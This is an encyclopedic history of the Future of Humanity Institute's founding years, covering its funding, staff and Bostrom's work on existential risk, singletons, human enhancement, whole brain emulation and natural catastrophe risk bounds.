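# The Future of Humanity Institute's founding years, 2005 to 2008

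## The founding of the institute and its programme

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including how humans might die out and how technology might change them. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in November 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. In its first three years, it was a handful of people who worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. It later became known for its work on artificial intelligence.

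### The basic terms

The concept at the centre of the institute's work, existential risk, is older than the institute. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people a risk threatens, and by intensity, meaning how badly it would hurt each of them. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity can be endurable or terminal, and a terminal outcome kills its victims or cripples them beyond recovery. Of the six resulting categories, two are personal, with car theft as an endurable example and a fatal crash as a terminal one. At the local level, a national recession is endurable and genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and Bostrom defined them as risks where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail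 its potential".

Extinction is only one kind of existential risk. Bostrom used the term "bang" for a fairly sudden disaster in which intelligent life dies out. In a "crunch", human life goes on but can never develop into anything beyond itself. A "shriek" is an advanced future confined to a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is one that gradually loses the things people now value. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He treated the probabilities as subjective, so the first atomic explosion counted as an existential risk because some people at the time feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know that it could not have.

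The Future of Humanity Institute used "global catastrophic risk" more broadly than "existential risk", to mean a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

Human enhancement means using medicine or technology to raise human capacities above their normal level rather than to cure disease, for example by giving a healthy student a drug that sharpens memory. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to radically improve their bodies, minds and lifespans. In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), Bostrom described human nature as "a work-in-progress" and wrote that transhumanists hope to become posthuman, which means having at least one capacity far beyond what any present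 human can reach without new technology.

Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks connects risk with human enhancement through the category he called a "crunch". Under this category, a world of healthy, peaceful, ordinary humans who could never become posthuman would be an existential disaster, as extinction would. Someone who sees nothing wrong with staying human would not accept that. It follows from Bostrom's definition only if most of humanity's potential lies beyond the present human condition, as transhumanists believe.

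### Martin's gift and the first programme

James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, describes this as the largest gift in the university's history up to then. It funded the James Martin 21st Century School, which was founded in June 2005 and later renamed the Oxford Martin School, and which brought together several research institutes. FHI started as one of them in November, with a small part of the money, enough for a few people for three years. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* puts the founding of FHI in June, which is the School's date, but the institute's own first report on its achievements counts from November.

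How Bostrom got his share is less certain. He had a postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's philosophy faculty and had already come across Martin, who produced a documentary in which Bostrom appeared. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in enhancement, told him that Martin was planning to fund research on the future, and Bostrom put his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, retold by Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for big donors, and their conversation led to the funding. No first-hand account supports this. Martin died in 2013, and Bostrom, who can no longer say which dinner happened when, insists that there was no single turning point.

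It is hard to see who other than Martin would have paid for FHI. Anders Sandberg, who worked there almost from the start, writes in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that academic funders like prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of them. Martin also spoke up for the institute on his visits to Oxford. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the School continued to fund it directly until 2012.

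The Future of Humanity Institute's first web page went up before the institute had hired anyone. On it, Bostrom wrote that the institute aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects", and he listed four research programmes, each as a set of questions.

- *Global catastrophic risks.* What are the biggest threats to human survival, how probable are they, what methods does their study require, and are there cost-effective ways to reduce them?
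- *Maximizing human potential.* How could science and medicine improve thinking, healthy lifespan, mood and reproductive choice, and how can anyone tell in advance whether an intervention will really make life better?
- *Ethics and public perception of human enhancement.* How do people in different cultures judge changes to the human condition, and are their judgements justified or products of bias?
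- *The impacts of future technologies and human transformation.* What would artificial intelligence or molecular manufacturing (building things with molecular precision) do to the human future? This programme also took in some odder arguments about probability, such as the simulation argument, on which we may be living inside a computer simulation.

Two of the four programmes were directly about enhancement, and the last included artificial intelligence as one example. The list soon shrank, and in a speech at the institute's welcome event Bostrom spoke of three streams of work: enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying big questions. According to Sandberg's report, these three interests took shape gradually.

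### Staff, grants and output

Sandberg, a Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, interviewed in July 2005 and started work in January 2006. Like Bostrom, he belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community. Rebecca Roache joined in 2006 to work on the ethics of enhancement and new technology. Rafaela Hillerbrand, who studied decisions under risk and uncertainty, and Nicholas Shackel, whose field was theoretical ethics, joined that December. Sandberg remembers three salaried researchers besides the director in this period, while the Timelines Wiki lists four. They had temporary contracts and no duty to teach. They worked in Littlegate House, an office building on St Ebbe's Street, alongside the slightly older Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, with which FHI shared rooms and projects.

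The first large project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. The Oxford partners, FHI and the Uehiro Centre, handled the part on cognitive enhancement, meaning the improvement of memory, attention and other mental abilities. Sandberg built the project's website in March 2006 and helped to run its workshops in May 2006 and March 2007. He says openly that the group would produce the "deliverables" the grant required and use the protection of the grant to pursue the questions it cared about.

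By its own count, the institute produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, with 32 more in preparation, as well as 43 articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations. That is about two journal papers a month, a great deal for so few people. But Sandberg has admitted that a fair amount of this output may have served the grants more than the institute's purpose. The publications also covered a wide range of subjects. The Timelines Wiki includes among those of August 2007 a volume of essays on Wittgenstein, which Guy Kahane of FHI co-edited.

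In June 2011, users of the online forum LessWrong who were discussing FHI's funding needs questioned its productivity and complained that its broad research lacked a clear focus. In a reply that Sandberg reprints, the institute accepted the criticism and attributed the problem to its funding. It said that without enough unrestricted gifts it had to "chase academic funding pots", and that the grants then obliged it to do less relevant work. It added that it would be unfortunate if private donors treated that work as a reason not to give. This explanation is plausible, though an institute seeking donors had reason to offer it. Sandberg's retrospective supports it and describes another pressure that gifts alone might not have removed. Members of other faculties sat on the appointment panels, so some of the people FHI hired had to produce what ordinary academics could recognise as work.

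### What is a Singleton?

Two of Bostrom's essays from these years set out the subject behind all this activity. The shorter, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), concerns who, if anyone, will be in charge. Bostrom took the mathematical term for a set with one member and applied it to any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

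A world government is one example of a singleton, but a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also used "agency" broadly. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an agency. So might a moral code that told its followers to favour one another, if enough people adopted it that everyone else had an interest in joining. A singleton need not be uniform inside, and could leave its inhabitants as free to pursue their own ends as a liberal democracy does.

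These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, where each party acting for itself produces a result that is bad for everyone. Bostrom's examples are arms races, a rush to colonize space that uses up resources nobody owns, the capture of enormous wealth or power by whoever first gets a decisive technology, and evolutionary competition that drives a population towards a way of life nobody would choose.

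The drawback of a singleton is that it concentrates risk. When a single country adopts ruinous policies, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and better-run neighbours provide a model for reformers. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, because it would have no rivals or neighbours. It might also never end, if surveillance and mind control allowed it to suppress every challenge from within, and it would then meet the definition of an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. Trying to create a singleton by force could be dangerous in itself.

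Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also expected better surveillance to make a singleton more likely, and thought a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology might do the same, while cryptography might make one less likely. The historical trend is weaker support than it looks, because every step so far has left several powers at the top, and a decline in their number doesn't show that only one will remain. The hypothesis gets more support from his broad definition of a singleton. If a convergence of values is enough, one could arise without anyone taking over the world. Bostrom used the term again in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on advanced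 AI, and the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good, has an entry on it.

### The Future of Humanity

The longer essay, *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2007), circulated as a draft two years before it appeared in print and examines which long-run futures are plausible. Bostrom first had to defend the attempt to predict them. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz had written that preparing for the future does not require accurate prediction, only a base of knowledge, the capacity to learn from experience, attention to the present and healthy institutions. Bostrom replied that these all rely on prediction, since experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and someone has to judge in advance which institutions will prove resilient. He added that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. For example, it may be impossible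 to say where a traveller will be one hour into a journey, but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five.

He then proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, research priorities affect when and in what order capabilities arrive, but not which ones humanity eventually obtains. Using this conjecture, he divided the possible futures into four families.

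The first is extinction, by which Bostrom meant humanity dying out with no successor within, say, a hundred thousand years. He was not very worried about natural hazards, since humans had survived them for tens of thousands of years. He thought the serious dangers came from human activity, above all from technologies still to be developed. He cited several alarming estimates by other writers, but warned that people who think the danger is severe may be the most likely to write books about it.

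In the second family, recurrent collapse, civilization falls and rises again without end. This requires a cause that brings down every advanced civilization but never kills everyone, and that no civilization ever learns to counteract. The pattern also becomes less likely to survive as the cycles add up. If each cycle carries a 5 per cent chance that humanity either dies out or breaks through to something new, the chance that the pattern still holds after a hundred cycles is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. The pattern could continue for ever only if the chance of its ending in each cycle fell towards zero fast enough.

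The third family is a plateau, in which the human condition stays roughly as it is for good. Bostrom found a plateau at the present level implausible on its face, because it would have to begin during the fastest change in recorded history. The world economy would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost fifty times larger by 2100 if it kept growing at the rates of the previous half-century. In the more serious version, technology advances for a while and then levels off, and Bostrom asked what could stop it there.

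Physical law does not seem to rule out the technologies that would transform the human condition, since he saw no fundamental obstacle to them. Technical difficulty is a more plausible barrier, but a long series of hard steps only delays these technologies if each step is feasible. To stop humanity permanently, every route, whether through biotechnology, nanotechnology or artificial intelligence, would have to meet a barrier that no sequence of smaller steps could get round. The remaining possibility is that humanity decides to stop, but that decision would have to overcome the present momentum of research, bind every country and every underground laboratory, and hold for tens of thousands of years. If enforcing it took worldwide surveillance or mind control, those measures might change human life so much that the result would no longer be a human condition.

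The case against a plateau depends heavily on the definition of posthumanity, the fourth family of scenarios. For Bostrom, a civilization becomes posthuman if it has more than a trillion people, a life expectancy above 500 years, or little psychological suffering, among other conditions, or if it undergoes any change of comparable size. Each of these changes is large, but a plateau has to avoid all of them indefinitely. Bostrom admitted that the definition was vague and arbitrary. He also conceded that a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance might maintain a plateau for longer than a cycle of collapse could last. Such a system would be a singleton. If a world kept static by a singleton counts as posthuman, part of the case against a plateau is a matter of labelling. If it doesn't, a plateau is more plausible than the rest of the argument suggests.

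The transition to posthumanity could be slow or abrupt. Bostrom took seriously the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at making further improvements, but he did not think this feedback alone would produce one. The easiest improvements come first, and an explosion occurs only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

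### Overcoming Bias

Thinking about such questions required people to guard against their own habits of mind, and the institute's interest in method soon found a public outlet. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, launched the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. He recalls that he became a research associate of FHI at about the same time, and that getting tenure the year before had freed him to start blogging. The LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* dates the first posts, including his instructions on how to join, to 20 November. The blog's theme was that people tend to be overconfident and think wishfully, and then to believe they have already corrected for both.

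Three days later, a notice on another blog, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), described the venture as part of FHI, but the connection was looser than that. The bloggers explain on Overcoming Bias' *About* page that none of the organizations they list as supporters paid them to write or necessarily endorsed their views. FHI lent the blog its name and some of its people: an early list of 21 contributors includes Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache and Shackel, along with economists who studied prediction markets, such as Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz.

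Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, however, did most of the writing. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, had corresponded with Bostrom since their days among the Extropians. In early 2009 he moved to his own site, LessWrong. According to the EA Forum, he founded it in March and used his old Overcoming Bias posts as its first content, arranged by theme into "sequences" for new readers to read in order. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his personal blog. FHI sponsored LessWrong too, but contributed little to the site directly.

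## Human enhancement and whole brain emulation

The habit of checking arguments for bias also shaped the institute's best-known paper on enhancement. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) argued that much of the opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Bostrom and Toby Ord, then a young philosopher at Oxford, supposed that genetic engineers had found a safe, affordable way to raise human intelligence, and considered only whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance. Nobody can calculate those consequences, so people have to rely partly on intuition, and a bias in that intuition can decide their answer.

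Psychologists had good evidence that the bias exists. In one experiment, students were randomly given either a decorated mug or a bar of chocolate. About 90 per cent declined to swap, although about half should have received the gift they liked less. Attachment to the mug could explain this without any error of judgement, so Bostrom and Ord also cited a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the well-served group, 60.2 per cent chose the service they already had, and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the badly served group, 58.3 per cent chose the service they already had, and 5.8 per cent chose the other group's more reliable service.

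### The Reversal Test

Some critics think that raising intelligence would do more harm than good, because cleverer people might get bored more easily, invent worse weapons or oppress everyone else. Bostrom and Ord asked these critics whether safely lowering intelligence would do good. Almost all of them would presumably say no, which commits them to believing that human intelligence happens to be at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse.

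The general rule is that anyone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease something must explain why the present level can't be improved. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Most points on a scale are not local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one.

Some views pass the reversal test. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever child they get, seems to want parents to have less control over their children than they have now, so he is not defending the present level. By contrast, the US President's Council on Bioethics listed problems with much longer lives in its report *Beyond Therapy*, said that it would not favour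 shorter ones either, and denied that the present lifespan was ideal. It did not explain how these positions were consistent.

Bostrom and Ord considered four ways to defend the present level of intelligence. One is that evolution has already found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. They gave several reasons to doubt this:

- Modern life rewards literacy and long concentration on abstract material far more than life on the savanna did.
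- Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth harder, but food is now plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans.
- Evolution may never have hit on the right combination of mutations, especially if a half-developed version of the trait was harmful.
- Natural selection favours reproduction rather than happiness, and a capacity for cruelty may have helped our ancestors to reproduce.

Janhonen's *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* defended the bias itself on similar grounds, suggesting that such inclinations probably still have some adaptive value. But the same doubts apply to a reluctance to change, which may have suited a world where change was usually dangerous.

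Another defence appeals to transition costs. Even if the metric system is better than American units, switching to it may not be worth the trouble. More intelligent children might need new school curricula and harder games, but Bostrom and Ord replied that society would bear these costs once and keep the benefits permanently.

The argument from risk is harder to dismiss. Bostrom and Ord said that uncertainty is a reason against enhancement only if the expected harms outweigh the expected gains. They imagined a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen art, music or literature, nor could it have foreseen nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thought that the main threats to human survival came from human technology. Bostrom and Ord answered that intelligence also helps people cope with dangers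 such as pandemics. That is true, but it doesn't show whether greater intelligence reduces the overall danger or increases it.

The last defence appeals to person-affecting ethics, which holds that an act is good only if it benefits people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. This view gives no general reason to create cleverer people. But hardly anyone would eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent, so existing people seem to have a reason to become slightly more intelligent. They would also benefit from a more capable younger generation, which could look after them in old age.

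### The Double Reversal Test

Bostrom and Ord then described a case meant to take account of all four defences together. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply. It will cause mild brain damage, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. It seems clear that people should take the therapy. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone more intelligent than people were before the disaster. Bostrom and Ord asked whether people should then add more poison to the water to stay as they are.

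Bostrom and Ord thought it would be absurd to add the extra poison. But leaving the water alone has the same result as enhancing people who were never poisoned, so if the result is good in the first case, it should be good in the second. "Status quo" can mean either the present level of intelligence or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. People who favour the therapy but refuse the extra poison are preserving the status quo in the first sense when they accept the therapy, and in the second sense when they refuse the poison.

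This is a strong argument about consequences, because it is hard to find any difference between the two outcomes that matters enough. It has less force against someone who thinks repairing damage is morally different from improving on health. Bostrom and Ord accepted that such differences might exist and set them aside.

### Is it irrational to prefer what exists?

The philosopher Jacob Nebel argued in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that a preference for the status quo need not be irrational. He relied on a principle from the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Bible, for example, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. The new children do not make up for the first, and Job has good reason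 to wish that the first had lived.

Nebel applied this to intelligence. Raising or lowering it might damage something valuable that exists now, such as our ways of life, so a critic has a reason for opposing both changes. He called this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of higher intelligence could still outweigh the loss.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, asked whether Cohen's principle rules out enhancement and concluded that it mostly doesn't. They argued that All Souls College in Oxford remained the same institution when it installed electricity, though it would not if it turned its chapel into a gym. A drug that prevented the mental decline of old age would preserve something valuable. Improving a thing is also different from replacing it, and parents can love a child and still want the child to do better. They accepted, however,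 that the principle counts against some sudden, radical changes, and that people should regret what they lose even when a change is right.

The poisoned water example also counts against Nebel's argument. When the poison is about to disappear, people are used to living at their present level of intelligence, and Cohen's principle gives them some reason to protect that way of life. If that reason were strong enough to rule out enhancement, it should come close to justifying adding more poison. Since almost nobody would do that, the reason is probably weak, at least for small changes.

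The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* replies more bluntly that Cohen's principle is just status quo bias turned into a theory. This assumes that the preference is irrational, which Nebel disputes. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argued that Bostrom and Ord had missed one way of meeting their burden of proof, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

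### Posthuman dignity

The Reversal Test works best for small changes because, as Bostrom and Ord admitted in a footnote, a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Becoming posthuman would be a very large change, so Bostrom needed other arguments for it, which he made in two essays.

"In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" was a reply to "bioconservatives", who oppose using technology to change human nature. Bostrom published it in June 2005, five months before the institute opened. His main opponents were Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama.

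In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass accepted medicine itself but worried that using biotechnology to pursue perfection of body and mind could damage "the highest and richest possibilities of human life". He thought human nature was a gift that deserved special respect. He argued that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanize him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might do the same. If people ever mastered their own nature completely, Kass expected them to end up drugged, shallow and satisfied, like the characters in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

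Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that cancer, dementia and a tendency to commit murder are natural too, so being natural does not make something good. He also pointed out that Huxley's characters are not posthuman. Their rulers deliberately stunted most of them, and Bostrom thought the best protection against such rulers was to let individuals choose for themselves. This answers Kass's example well but his worry less well, because people could freely choose drugged contentment. Bostrom accepted that some might degrade themselves, but preferred education and persuasion to a ban.

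Fukuyama was more concerned about equality. He believed that all human beings share an essential quality, "Factor X", that gives them a higher moral status than the rest of nature. If people gave up this idea, infants, disabled people or the unenhanced might lose their claim to equal treatment. Bostrom distinguished two meanings of dignity: a basic moral status, and a kind of excellence that people have to different degrees. He thought posthumans could have both. Western societies had already extended full moral status to women, men without property and non-white people, and nobody else had to lose it.

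Those earlier extensions may not be a close parallel, though. They corrected false beliefs about people who had always been as capable as anyone else, whereas posthumans really would be more capable, and some might claim a higher status because of it. Bostrom answered the related fear that posthumans would kill or enslave ordinary people by arguing that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already do this to the shortest tenth, and that laws and institutions help to prevent it.

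In the later essay *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, Bostrom (2008) argued that some posthuman lives would be very good and that it could be very good for people alive now to become posthuman. He concentrated on healthy lifespan, cognition and emotion. The second claim is harder to defend, because someone might doubt that they would still be the same person afterwards, or worry about abandoning their commitments and way of life. The title suggests a comparison with growing up, which changes a child profoundly but which few people regard as a harm. Nebel's argument is strongest here, because an adult has many more settled commitments to give up than a child does.

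### Cognitive enhancement and the evolutionary heuristic

Bostrom and Sandberg also wrote about enhancement in more practical terms, partly funded by the ENHANCE grant. Their survey of cognitive enhancement, published in 2009, covered education, mental training, drugs such as modafinil, magnetic stimulation of the brain, genetic modification, brain implants and software. They saw no sharp line between the familiar methods and the new ones. Rules about lead in paint, bicycle helmets and folic acid in cereal already protect people's brains, so governments have long treated cognition as a public concern. But drug regulation was designed around disease, which made it hard to get a drug approved for healthy people. Bostrom and Sandberg wanted regulators to accommodate enhancement, and thought public money could support research and wider access.

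In another 2009 paper, *The Wisdom of Nature*, they turned the evolutionary objection into a rule for judging proposed enhancements: ask why evolution has not already made the change if it is so beneficial. They accepted three kinds of answer. The trade-offs may have changed, as they have for a brain that needs a lot of food, now that food is easier to get. Evolution may favour different things from those people value. Or evolution may have been unable to produce the change, for example because it required several mutations at once. If none of these answers fits, the change probably has a hidden drawback.

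The evolutionary heuristic is more cautious than Bostrom and Ord's Reversal Test, because it puts the burden of proof on people who want to change things rather than on those who want to keep them as they are. A proposal can satisfy both the heuristic and the test. The heuristic is more useful for choosing between particular drugs or genes, since it directs attention to what might go wrong.

The institute began to wind down its work on cognitive enhancement around 2010. According to Sandberg, academics and the public were still very interested, but the field seemed likely to matter much less over the coming years than global catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. He kept working on the ethics of neuroscience. He describes the change as typical of FHI, which tried to take up neglected subjects early and leave them to others once they were established.

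### The brain emulation roadmap

Whole brain emulation would be a far more radical enhancement than any drug. It would involve scanning a particular brain in detail and building software that behaves as that brain would, which might allow people to make back-up copies of themselves. FHI held a workshop on the subject in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The thirteen participants thanked in the resulting report included neuroscientists and nanotechnology researchers as well as Hanson, Ord, Roache and Shackel. They discussed whether emulation could be done, leaving aside ethics and personal identity.

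In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces only some properties of a system, such as its outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause that behaviour. If a brain in state x(t) receives input I, its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where f is the rule by which the brain changes state. A program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance, and emulates it if the program's states can be paired one to one with the brain's and, under that pairing, also change by rule f. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, so no copy would match the original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a looser standard, which requires only that the errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise.

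Emulation requires three capabilities:

- *Scanning.* Technicians have to preserve a brain, cut it into sections without losing track of which cells connect, and image all of it.
- *Interpretation.* Software has to correct the images, trace the cells, find the synapses (the junctions between neurons) and estimate how each part behaves.
- *Simulation.* A computer has to run the resulting model, together with a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment.

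In principle, whole brain emulation requires knowing only what the brain's parts are and how each one responds to its neighbours, not fully understanding how the brain produces thought.

That hope depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on its smallest details. For example, a programmer can copy a computer's logic without modelling the electric currents in its chips. A turbulent fluid has no scale separation, so a prediction has to include everything down to the smallest scale. Nobody knew which kind of system the brain was, but there was some evidence against scale separation, since stimulating a single neuron can affect an animal's decisions. Sandberg and Bostrom said that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no scale separation.

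John Fiala, one of the participants, proposed a scale of eleven levels of detail, from broad mental functions at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll, most participants thought that emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. The participants agreed that levels 4 to 6 would require scans with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A human brain contains about 10²¹ blocks of that size, so storing one byte for each would take about a billion terabytes. The poll covered a small group of experts who were already interested in emulation.

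Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power a brain emulation at each level of detail would need to run in real time, and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy that much power if computers kept getting cheaper at the usual rate.

| Level | What the model includes | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Neurons, their firing and the changing state of their synapses | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴ | 2019 |
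| 5 | Also electric currents, voltages and ion channels | 10²² | 10⁴ | 2033 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 |

Moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the computing power by ten million and adds 25 years. The dates are for hardware alone and assume that the scan and the model already exist. The first date was too early. Frontier, an American supercomputer, reached 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, but it cost about $600 million, although chips designed for AI now perform less precise operations much more cheaply. Artificial intelligence has also overtaken emulation, a risk that Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned.

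Brain mapping has made real progress, but on much smaller brains. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple level 4 model, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 500 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. When FHI reunited many of the original participants in 2023, Sandberg concluded that many of the "blue-sky visions" of 2007 had become practical reality. This is a fair description of scanning and mapping, but not of human emulation.

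A common objection is that a map of the connections leaves out too much of what the brain does. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Decades later they still could not use it to reproduce the worm's behaviour reliably. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that signals often did not travel as the wiring predicted. One reason was that neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance, outside the synapses.

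The roadmap allows for this, since its more detailed levels include the brain's chemistry. The fly model also shows that wiring alone can predict some behaviour. But if the missing chemistry matters as much in people as in worms, level 4 will not be enough. Emulation would then need the computing power of level 6 or beyond, and a way to measure chemical activity that ordinary electron microscope images of preserved tissue do not show.

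## Estimating the chance of human extinction

The institute's other main subject was whether humanity will survive long enough to use such technologies. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but that alone does not show that disasters big enough to end it are very rare, because nobody would be here to notice if one had happened. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion of evidence that arises because observers can exist only under certain conditions. In its first three years the institute produced several papers on how to allow for such effects, and on how far to trust an expert who calculates that a disaster is almost impossible.

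### Natural catastrophes

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) is about how often natural events destroy or permanently sterilize a planet. Bostrom wrote it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and *Nature* published a short version within weeks of the institute's opening. Some of the events, such as asteroid impacts and nearby supernovas, are familiar, and astronomers can measure how often they happen. Others are speculative. A microscopic black hole might swallow the Earth from inside, or a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical strange matter, might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. In vacuum decay, a patch of empty space would drop to a lower energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

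The Earth's age alone cannot show that such catastrophes are rare. Suppose that vacuum decay sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Nearly every planet would be lost early on, but in a large enough universe a few would survive by chance for billions of years, and all observers would live on those few. Their planet's long survival would give them no reason to expect it to last much longer.

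For most of the speculative disasters, Tegmark and Bostrom looked at other planets and stars instead of relying on Earth's survival. No other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old. We would still be here if those objects had been destroyed, so their survival is evidence that such disasters are rare. This method doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would expand at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it arrived.

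For that case they used the date the Earth formed. If a region suffers a catastrophe on average once in a time τ, its chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−t/τ). If habitable planets form at a rate f(t) at time t after the Big Bang, the formation dates that observers find for their own planets will follow a distribution proportional to f(t)e^(−t/τ). The time that observers take to evolve doesn't affect this distribution, because it reduces the number of survivors by the same factor whatever the planet's formation date.

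If catastrophes were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. With one catastrophe per billion years, for example, a region is about 60 times less likely to last 9.1 billion years than to last 5 billion. The Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore ruled out an average gap between catastrophes of less than 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and of less than 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent confidence. They summarized this as an upper limit of one catastrophe per billion years.

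The limit also applies to particle accelerators, because cosmic rays produce the same kinds of collisions naturally. A safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York, had suggested that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least a thousand times more often than the machine. Dividing one in a billion by a thousand gives a risk of at most 10⁻¹² a year. The calculation assumes a constant rate of catastrophes and relies on a model of planet formation that could shift the result by perhaps 20 per cent. It does not cover dangers that only technology makes possible, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes.

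The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent soon found a mistake. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent 2005) points out that an asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. A planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving its next 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so its formation date can't be used to estimate the danger. The factor e^(−t/τ) is correct only for a catastrophe that also ruins a region before any planet forms there, as vacuum decay does. The extended version of the original paper includes thanks to Kent for spotting loopholes, and it uses the formation date only for vacuum decay.

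Kent also argued that, on cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report supported a factor of ten rather than a thousand, which would raise the limit on the risk from accelerators to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. He further denied that even 10⁻¹² was "reassuringly small" when the Earth was at stake. Counting only the six billion people then alive, that risk amounts to an expected loss of 0.006 lives a year, so this objection depends mostly on counting the future generations who would never be born.

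### When the safety argument is wrong

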